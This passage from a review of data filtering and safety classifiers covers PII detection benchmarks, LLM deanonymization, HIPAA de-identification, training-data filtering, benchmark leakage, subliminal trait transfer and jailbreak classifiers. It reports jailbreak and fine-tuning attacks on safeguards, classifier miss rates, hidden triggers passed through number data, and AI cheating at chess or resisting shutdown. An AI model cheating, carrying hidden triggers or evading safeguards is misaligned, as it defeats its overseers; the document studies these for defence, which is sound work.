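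Hsu and Berlin isolated the effect of definitions more cleanly by scoring the same outputs, from one detector at one threshold, against two sets of labels. On the public dataset they had relabelled to require context, the detector's recall on Social Security numbers was 92% under the new labels and 24% under the original ones. If a company compares two products by their published recall, the difference could easily come from how each test defined personal data.

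Another distinction is whether a text discloses a fact about someone or only mentions that kind of fact. "Religion: Hindu" in an employee's record discloses that person's religion, while the word "Religion" in a hate speech policy reveals nothing about anyone. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 13,427 synthetic texts in 25 languages, with labels for 51 types of personal data. Each labelled item is also marked as disclosed or not disclosed, and the second group includes hypothetical cases ("if your accrual were 1.25 sick days per month"), denials, examples and empty form fields.

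The surrounding words usually determine whether an item is a disclosure. Two people checked 510 items from the dataset and agreed with its disclosure labels 99.7% of the time, so people find this distinction of meaning easy. Vats and colleagues didn't break down the detectors' results by disclosure, so it is unknown whether filters can make the distinction as easily. A filter that can't make it would mask the policy on hate speech along with the employee's record.

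Vats and colleagues reported recall by how sensitive the data is, and the results don't match a simple contrast between formats and meanings. The most sensitive group includes religion, health, sexual orientation and criminal offences, but also dates of birth. Presidio found 7% of these items, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Both language models did better on this group than on less sensitive data such as names and account numbers. Vats and colleagues suggest that their synthetic texts may make sensitive facts easy to notice. "Religion: Catholic" is a much plainer statement than most people would make in conversation.

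Presidio also did badly on items that were abbreviated or hidden. It found 23% of complete items, 2% of partial ones such as "J. Smith", and 7% of obfuscated ones. But the obfuscated group includes already-masked placeholders such as "[NAME]". Most companies would want a filter to ignore those, so some of these misses are correct. The human checkers also had trouble agreeing on sensitivity. They agreed on 90.5% of items, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

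The lowest scores in this field come from a dataset that combines many definitions. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten public datasets with more than 80 kinds of label into one collection with 48 types. Presidio scored highest of the eight detectors tested on it, with an F1 of only 0.1385. Jha attributes the low scores to each detector working only in the domain it was trained for. That is true of at least one, a model for financial reports, which had a precision of 0.70 but a recall of 0.02.

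Even so, many of the items labelled in PIIBench aren't personal data. Of the 3,383 items in Jha's test, 873 are tags from company accounts, such as revenue and earnings per share. A detector that found all the other items but none of these would have a recall of 74% and an F1 of at most 0.85. The type for persons includes ages, heights and eye colours as well as names, so a detector that finds only names will miss many items of that type. The collection also has separate types called PERSON and NAME, and Jha counts a detection as correct only if both the type and the exact boundaries match. A detector that labels "Ben Morgan" as PERSON may therefore be marked wrong if the text comes from a dataset that used NAME.

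Two results suggest that the scoring is also at fault. Presidio scored zero on IP addresses in PIIBench, and Jha says it doesn't cover them, but it found every IP address in *Mind the Gap*. Another detector, Piiranha, was trained on a dataset that supplies about 23% of the records in PIIBench, yet its overall recall was below 4%. If it had found even a third of the items from that dataset, its overall recall would probably have been higher. The PIIBench scores show that combining datasets without relabelling them gives unreliable results, but they are poor evidence of how much personal data a detector would miss in practice.

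### Identity without identifiers

A filter could find every name, number and address in a text and still leave the writer identifiable. OpenAI warns that its Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool". This problem predates language models. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, date of birth and gender are together enough to single out 87% of the US population.

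To see why, suppose 8,500 people live in a ZIP code. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders give about 58,000 combinations, or nearly seven per resident. If birth dates are spread evenly, the chance that nobody else in the ZIP code shares a given resident's combination is (1 − 1/58,000)^8,499, or about 86%. None of the three facts is rare by itself. Roughly ten thousand Americans may share a full date of birth, but very few of them live in the same ZIP code.

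Ordinary prose can reveal personal facts without stating them. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a short message that complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, mentions the price of karak (a spiced tea), and recalls watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. The message has no name, address or date of birth, but a reader can guess that the writer lives in Doha and is around 30. Language models can make such guesses too. According to *SPARC* (2026), Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could infer personal attributes from 520 real Reddit profiles without having memorised the text.

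It may then take little more to identify the person by name. Lermen and colleagues took 338 Hacker News users who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and gave a language model with web access a description of each user. The model correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and gave a wrong name for 25. People who publicly link their accounts aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say these profiles are much easier to identify than most anonymous ones. They think the false positive rate is more likely than the recall to hold for other users.

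Wen and Li published newer figures in *AgentDoxx* (October 2026). They generated 822 interviews about people's work from public information about real individuals, and removed or disguised the direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model setups each named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. Without web search, three of the models still named 15–28% from what they had learned in training.

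These rates would be far too high for the general public, because Wen and Li chose people who had introduced themselves on a public forum and linked to a web page about themselves. In 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released in anonymised form, they could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants. Even 3.4% would be serious for a hospital or court that had promised everyone anonymity.

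Removing names did little to protect identifiable speakers. Wen and Li took a sample of transcripts whose speakers had been correctly identified by models, and masked all the named entities, as a standard filter would. At least one model could still identify the speaker in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better and roughly halved the models' average accuracy, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details also make an interview less useful, since a researcher can no longer trust its information about the speaker.

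Wen and Li also told the models to respect privacy. Accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, the largest reduction of any measure they tested. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search. A filter that looked for names in the final answer would have passed all of these, even though the search record contained the name.

These cases are hard for a filter because the risk in a phrase depends on what else is public. "I run a bakery" describes thousands of people, but "I run the bakery on the island" may describe one. When Wen and Li's reviewers prepared the interviews, they removed a company's name if the speaker had founded the company, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there. The name was the same string in both cases, so the reviewers had to consider how many people the whole sentence could describe. A filter that examines only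 the text can make a rough guess at that number. To do better, it would have to search the web for the speaker as an attacker would, and its answer could be out of date when someone publishes a new page.

### A fixed list or an expert's judgement

HIPAA, the 1996 US law that protects health information, addresses this difficulty by giving hospitals two ways to "de-identify" medical records, which they can then share more freely. Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* describes both. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 specified kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert uses statistical or scientific principles to determine that the risk of identification is "very small".

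The Safe Harbor list resembles a filter's specification. It includes names, phone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers and medical record numbers, and software can look for most of them. It also addresses Sweeney's combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender by reducing birth dates to the year and ZIP codes to their first three digits. In a three-digit area with 300,000 people, each of the 160 combinations of birth year and gender would match nearly 1,900 people on average, compared with about one for the full details.

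Two parts of Safe Harbor can't be reduced to patterns, though. The list ends with a catch-all for any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, according to the law firm Bricker Graydon. A note that the patient once won a Nobel Prize in chemistry might contain such a characteristic, and no list of formats would include it. The condition about actual knowledge is even harder to reduce to patterns, because it concerns what the hospital's staff know. Two hospitals could hold the same record with the same words removed, and only one might meet the condition.

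Expert Determination addresses the risk directly, but no uniform standard defines a "very small" risk, and the expert has to set the level according to the data and the setting (Network for Public Health Law, 2020). The same records might pass if five researchers will use them in a locked room, but fail if they will be published on a website. Two competent experts could presumably disagree, much as the human checkers of REDACT disagreed about how sensitive an item was.

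*A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) observes that Safe Harbor reduces a hospital's legal risk because the law sets the standard, but that it can damage research. Someone studying asthma near a motorway needs more than the three ZIP code digits that Safe Harbor allows. Under the other route, an expert may allow the full code if the other details are vague enough. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers is much easier to automate for a hospital with millions of notes, but a detector that finds only 39% of names doesn't satisfy the rule.

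The US health department's guidance accepts that both routes leave some risk of identification even when a hospital applies them properly, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site. Yet *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) points out that HIPAA no longer regulates the data once it counts as de-identified, though other laws and ethical rules may.

HHS published its *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* in 2012, when identifying someone from a free-text note usually took a skilled person hours. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 per profile for a model to attempt it. An expert can account for that change, and the Network for Public Health Law notes that some experts put a time limit on their certificates because risks change. Safe Harbor's list of formats stays the same as searches get cheaper, so a hospital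 can remove everything on it and still release notes that have become easier to trace.

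## What can filtering training data remove, and what does it leave?

Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from web pages collected in April 2019, and used it to train early large language models. To keep out offensive text, they discarded every page containing a word on a public list of slurs, obscenities and sexual terms. Programmers had compiled the list to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version built without this filter.

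The word list deleted 30 million of 395 million pages, about 8%, but 21% of the text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list also deleted 42% of the pages that a dialect model classified as African American English, compared with 6% of those it classified as white American English. The dialect model may have treated swearing as a sign of dialect, which would exaggerate the gap. The list did not remove hateful pages that used no listed word. Dodge and colleagues advised developers to stop using word lists on web text.

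### Removing a subject

Word lists work better when the aim is to remove a technical subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used one to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. The paper focuses on open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) anyone can download. The developer can't filter prompts on other people's computers or recall the copies, so it can only try to publish a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

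The procedure had four steps:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the biology in question and drew up a list of key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A program searched every document in the training data for these terms. It passed documents with fewer than two of them, which made up 91.58% of the main training set.
3. In the strict version, the program deleted everything else. In the other version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents during the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. This lowered the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.
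4. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (another name for weights) from scratch on each version, and on unfiltered data for comparison. Each model saw 550 billion tokens, because other text replaced whatever the filter had removed.

The strict filter checks whether a document uses the vocabulary of a subject, which can be read directly from the text. It doesn't check whether the document is dangerous. It deletes 8% of documents, and most of those must be harmless, since much less of the web than that is about biological weapons. C4's list deleted about the same share of pages, but O'Brien and colleagues could check whether their deletions hurt the model, and they found no loss on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

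O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge by proxy, with multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless facts. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. With all the options visible, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model. But circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics, lowered scores further.

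Filtering had a clearer advantage when someone tried to undo the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) on the kind of biology text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models still resisted it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models no dangerous biology.

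The attack's ten thousand steps took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, which someone could probably rent for about a hundred dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good material to train on. The proxy documents and questions, together with similar sets for other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

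Filtering removed facts, but the models could also still read and use those facts when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The danger is somewhat limited because a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model. A company that runs its own model could even use this result to its advantage by giving trusted biologists access to a database that other customers can't use.

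### Filtering word by word

Deleting whole documents discards useful text if only a sentence in each is unwanted. It can also leave unwanted material in the documents that remain, and models learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing weapons knowledge while keeping related science. A classifier labelled each token in the training data as medical or not. In both versions of the method, the model never learned to predict the medical tokens. In one it still read them, and in the other a blank placeholder replaced them. A football report, for example, would lose only the words about a player's torn ligament.

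To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford estimated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it was about one seven-thousandth of the computing power used to train the filtered model. When they filtered whole documents instead of blanking out tokens, it was about one thirtieth. The model trained with blanked-out tokens scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Its answers to health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct.

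Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, at least from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. This is encouraging because larger models might have been better at piecing together medical knowledge from whatever the filter missed. Labelling errors weakened the effect, but Rathi and Radford could compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, which removed more harmless text along with the medical text. These models are tiny by current standards, though, and token filtering doesn't stop a user from pasting a medical textbook into the prompt.

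In practice, filtering can be simpler. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing near-duplicates, sexual content and personal data from a new model's training text. The model's developer lists detection tailored to individual harms as future work.

### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has a less consistent record with behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it can durably remove knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. They doubt that it works as well on propensities, such as a tendency to write abusively or go along with harmful requests, because a model needs no precise knowledge to show them. For example, a model can learn how people insult each other from novels and cookery blogs, which don't contain enough information to reconstruct a laboratory method.

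They proposed this to reconcile their own result with two others. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. Each model then received the same safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. A model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one pretrained only on text with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%.

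Maini and colleagues think the second model hadn't seen enough harmful material to learn how to respond to it. Adding material worked better than removing it. Compliance fell to 33.6% when they put unsafe pages back, rewritten to explain the dangers. Adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Filtering alone had raised compliance by five points, a small change by comparison. That rise could partly reflect the ordinary information the model lost along with the unsafe pages.

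Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained billion-parameter models on this clean text, taken from C4, and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table shows how toxic the models' output was for one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

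| Treatment after training | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Steering, medium strength | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Steering, high strength | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations as it writes, here to push it away from toxicity. Li and colleagues found that probes detected toxicity slightly more accurately in the model trained on 4chan data, so steering probably had a better-defined target there. Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Medium steering of the 4chan model worsened its predictions about as much as strong steering did for the clean model, but left the 4chan model far less toxic (8.2 against 19.8). The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of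 the training data.

The top row of the table shows that leaving out 4chan made the untreated model less toxic. It also made the toxicity harder to remove afterwards, which matters more if the developer treats the model before people use it. These results don't conflict because they measure different things, so a study of filtering has to specify whether it tests a model before or after its later training. C4 had already been filtered with the word list, and a model trained only on C4 still scored 41.4.

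Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether filtering could make a model less likely to choose misaligned actions, a tendency closer to the concerns of AI safety. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model may learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice and colleagues used word lists to remove most discussion of AI from the training data, about 9% of documents. They then gave 6.9-billion-parameter models thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%.

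Filtering did reduce a propensity by a useful amount, but adding text reduced it more. When Tice and colleagues kept the unfiltered data and mixed in about 1% of invented documents in which AI systems behave well, misaligned choices fell to 9%. Much of this benefit survived later training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model without them. A model trained on extra stories of AI behaving badly also did better than the unfiltered model after later training, much as Li and colleagues would expect.

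The scenarios are a crude measure. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the unfiltered model's 45% shows hardly any preference. The filter also removed favourable and neutral discussion of AI, so we can't attribute the improvement to removing the sinister stories alone.

Rathi and Radford's results bear on the other half of the hypothesis, because filtering removed medical knowledge even though it is spread across many documents. Their filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, but Maini and colleagues found that models need some exposure to harmful content to refuse it well. Perhaps a model can learn to decline questions on a subject it knows nothing about because it only has to recognise the subject, whereas it has to recognise cruelty to decline a cruel request.

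The existing studies can't show whether a target's rarity matters more than whether it is knowledge or a propensity, because they differ in almost everything besides the target. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether large amounts of fine-tuning could restore facts, while Maini and colleagues counted the harmful requests that a model agreed to. A better test would use the same model size, training text and attack throughout, and vary both the kind of target and how common it is. Researchers could try to remove widespread knowledge, such as cookery, and a rare propensity, such as replying in the style of one obscure poet. If filtering permanently removed the style but not the cookery, rarity would matter more than the kind of target.

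Filters may also have been detecting the wrong thing, because they classify whether a document is bad, when developers want to know what training on it will do. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter for fine-tuning data that predicts which bad behaviours a dataset will cause, then searches for the examples responsible. In a multiple-choice test on four models, this filter did better than an ordinary classifier on three and equally well on the fourth. In long simulated conversations, it did better only in the longest ones, which had 30 turns.

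### Leaked test questions

Developers also filter training data so that they can measure models accurately. If the data contains a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, a model can score well by remembering the answers. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact copies of test items, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For five tests that require a model to write text, between 2% and 25% of the correct answers were in C4 word for word.

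In the QNLI test, a model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. The sentences come from Wikipedia, so finding them in C4 doesn't mean anyone leaked the test, and a developer who deleted every page containing one would lose a lot of Wikipedia. Even an exact match doesn't prove that a model has an unfair advantage. A match matters much more if the training data also contains the correct answer.

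When OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data for test questions, it looked for shared runs of 8 to 13 words. This catches copies with a few changes but misses full paraphrases. Suppose a test asks, "A farmer has 17 sheep and all but 9 run away. How many are left?" A web page might put it as "Out of a flock of 17, only 9 stay when the others bolt. What is the size of the flock now?" The two versions share no two consecutive words, but a model that has learned the answer to one will probably get the other right. A translation into French would be just as hard to catch.

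A language model could compare meanings instead, but then someone has to decide how similar a page must be to a question before the filter removes it. A model should learn from a textbook page that teaches the fact behind a question, but a page that restates the question with its answer is a leak. Worked examples, revision guides and forum posts by people who have just sat the exam fall between the two.

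An experiment by Tice and colleagues, though designed for another purpose, shows how training on restated test questions can change a model's score. For each of 2,671 test scenarios, they generated thousands of news articles, stories and lectures about similar situations, but they generated none for another 1,503 scenarios. Training on the documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the first group and left it at 40% on the second. The model had apparently learned only about those particular situations. Training on the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate on both groups, from 45% to 9% and from 40% to 6%, which suggests a real change in the model's tendencies.

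A search for shared wording would probably have found little in these documents, but the second group of questions revealed the difference. Developers can make the same comparison on ordinary benchmarks if they have new questions of similar difficulty. Dodge and colleagues likewise favour tests with new questions. A developer can then check whether a question is newer than the training data, which is far easier than recognising a paraphrase. Some test makers also add a canary string, a unique marker that makes copies easy to find, but anyone who rewrites a question will leave the marker out.

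### Traits with no visible trace

A careful reader could spot a paraphrase because it has the same meaning as the original. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from data in which no reader would find any sign of it. They called this subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher instructs a "teacher" model to love cats and think about them all the time, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

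The filter in this experiment checks a rigid format without error, so every line it passes is a list of numbers. The trait still gets through because the teacher's instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. Those changes pass the trait to a student built from the same model, but not to one built from a different model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen model to count letters and then trained other models on its answers to unrelated questions. A second copy of Qwen improved from 27% to as much as 60% on letter counting. Nemotron, a model from another company, stayed below 10%, although it reached 81% when they trained it to count letters directly.

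In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from numbers the teacher wrote. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant amount in one direction, much as steering does. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers ends up with a similar shift, which also affects what it says about animals. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the shift in the teacher before it wrote the numbers, the trait almost disappeared from the student. They could also use steering to predict which traits would pass. Steering toward four of the 16 animals they tried, including frogs and giraffes, had no effect, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either. The explanation also shows why the student and teacher must share a model, since another model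 represents cats in a different direction.

Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. The effect was strongest with add-ons of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but in only 13% without it. A model with no such training named wolves in 9%.

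The effect is harder to dismiss after Dubiński and colleagues showed in 2026 that it can pass on traits more worrying than a fondness for animals. They tuned a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game and trained students on number sequences it generated. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on numbers, did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with a man's name. A developer who tested those students without using a woman's name would have missed this behavior.

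These experiments used conditions that favored transfer. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA throughout, and in the chess experiment and the main French one, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than the text. Training on text alone required 50 times as much data, and the French habit peaked at 17%. They don't claim to know how often such transfer happens in commercial training, but the condition of a shared starting model is fairly common. Beam's developer, for example, trained a separate safety teacher from its own pretrained model and then combined it with another teacher in a single model.

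Testing the student only for the teacher's trait can miss other traits it has picked up. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that a teacher told to love emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of their 900 tests, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. The method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) identified and blocked hidden traits without harming the student's performance on its task, in tests that mostly used animal preferences. A simpler precaution is to record which model wrote each piece of training data and avoid training a model on the output of a suspect model with the same base.

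That record would have to cover more than text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers, and a judge model with a hidden trait scored each answer. The trait could still reach the student, although the judge wrote none of the training data.

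## How well do classifiers recognise harmful content?

Filtering training data can't remove an ability that customers need, and students and engineers use much of the chemistry behind chemical weapons every day. Developers therefore also screen conversations as they happen. These filters have to recognise what a text means, in any wording or language, even when users try to get past them. In a few narrow subjects, they now do this well.

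### From a written policy to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field, because a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to a long series of questions.

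Anthropic built the filter in four steps:

1. Its staff wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what users may and may not get from the model. For chemical weapons, the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the restricted side includes purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model with no training in refusing harmful requests wrote questions across all these categories, followed by harmful and harmless answers to them.
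3. Other programs translated and paraphrased the examples and combined them with known jailbreaks. A language model also invented new attacks.
4. Anthropic fine-tuned two language models on the results, along with ordinary harmless text. One checks the user's prompt. The other checks the answer, and after every token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

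The third step is the main difference between this filter and a word list. A question keeps its meaning, and therefore its label, when a program translates it into Welsh. A classifier trained on thousands of such pairs has to rely on the meaning the versions share, because their wording differs.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000, and gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, but that version refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, for chemical weapons only, refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic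 by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

### Reading the question with the answer

The first system checked prompts and answers separately. But an answer like "yes, about twice as much" can't be understood without the prompt, and some attackers made the prompt and the answer each look harmless on their own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two checks with one classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. According to the working idea, this should help because the classifier has more of the surrounding text.

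It also took 50% more compute to run, so Cunningham and colleagues put a lightweight probe in front of it. The probe sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a fine-tuned language model, and the system combines the two scores for those cases. This works better than using either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes.

The probe was hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange, and harmful answers often begin with harmless sentences. Training it to score every such opening as harmful would teach it to flag ordinary introductions. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't stop an answer.

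The table compares four versions. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious breaches found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
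| The same, with a smaller classifier first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| The same, with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The testers found one breach in 198,000 attempts on the last system, whereas they would have found about four at the first system's rate. This is encouraging, but luck could explain much of the difference with numbers this small. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the version in the third row, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

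The savings in computation are much less doubtful. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0, one of its larger models.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The new design can't explain most of that fall, because the separate checks in the first row refused only 0.073%. Newer training data and different thresholds are more likely causes. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Almost all queries are harmless, so both definitions give nearly the same false positive rate. If 100 in a million queries were harmful, as in the earlier example, the system would refuse 500 of the million, and at most 20% of those refusals would be correct. That is ten times the precision of the filter in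 that example.

### Why a narrow policy is easier to learn

It is very hard for a classifier to judge whether a request is harmful, because the answer may depend on what the user plans to do. A narrow policy replaces that judgement with several specific questions, such as "Does this answer explain how to purify a restricted chemical?", that can be answered from the text regardless of who is asking. The policy also makes the training labels more consistent, because every example comes from the same written rules.

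Specifying what is permitted matters as much as specifying what is harmful. If chemistry appeared only in the harmful examples, a classifier could score well in training by flagging all chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted categories was essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. When the permitted examples include homework questions about acids, the classifier has to learn to distinguish them from harmful chemistry.

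Anthropic changed such a policy on a large scale in 2026. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it deliberately set the safeguards to catch too much and sent flagged requests to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this affected under 5% of sessions, but biology users were affected much more because the filter flagged almost all biology. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with expert advice, described the harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model then fell by about 85%.

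Much of that gain was easy because the starting point was so broad. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful content, but gives no recall figure. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. Anthropic mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Better wording can't distinguish a drug developer from a poisoner if both ask the same thing. For users like the drug developer, the company offers Claude Mythos, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model, available to organisations that apply for access.

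Later updates cut interruptions further. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. Yet three weeks after that release, Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. A filter that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more advanced one, because each miss could do more harm.

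### Google's probes on unfamiliar input

Cyber attacks are harder to recognise, because requests for help with them look like ordinary security work, which itself looks like ordinary programming. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Google's Gemini on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on input that differed from the training data. Any filter in real use encounters this difference, called distribution shift. The table gives error rates for a simple probe that averages over all tokens, the improved probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge.

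| Test | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

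The simple probe fails on long prompts because averaging dilutes the harmful part. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, 100 harmful tokens contribute about 0.01% of the score. The selected probe scores a prompt by its highest-scoring run of ten tokens. This fixed the problem without training on long prompts, which would have been 22 times as expensive.

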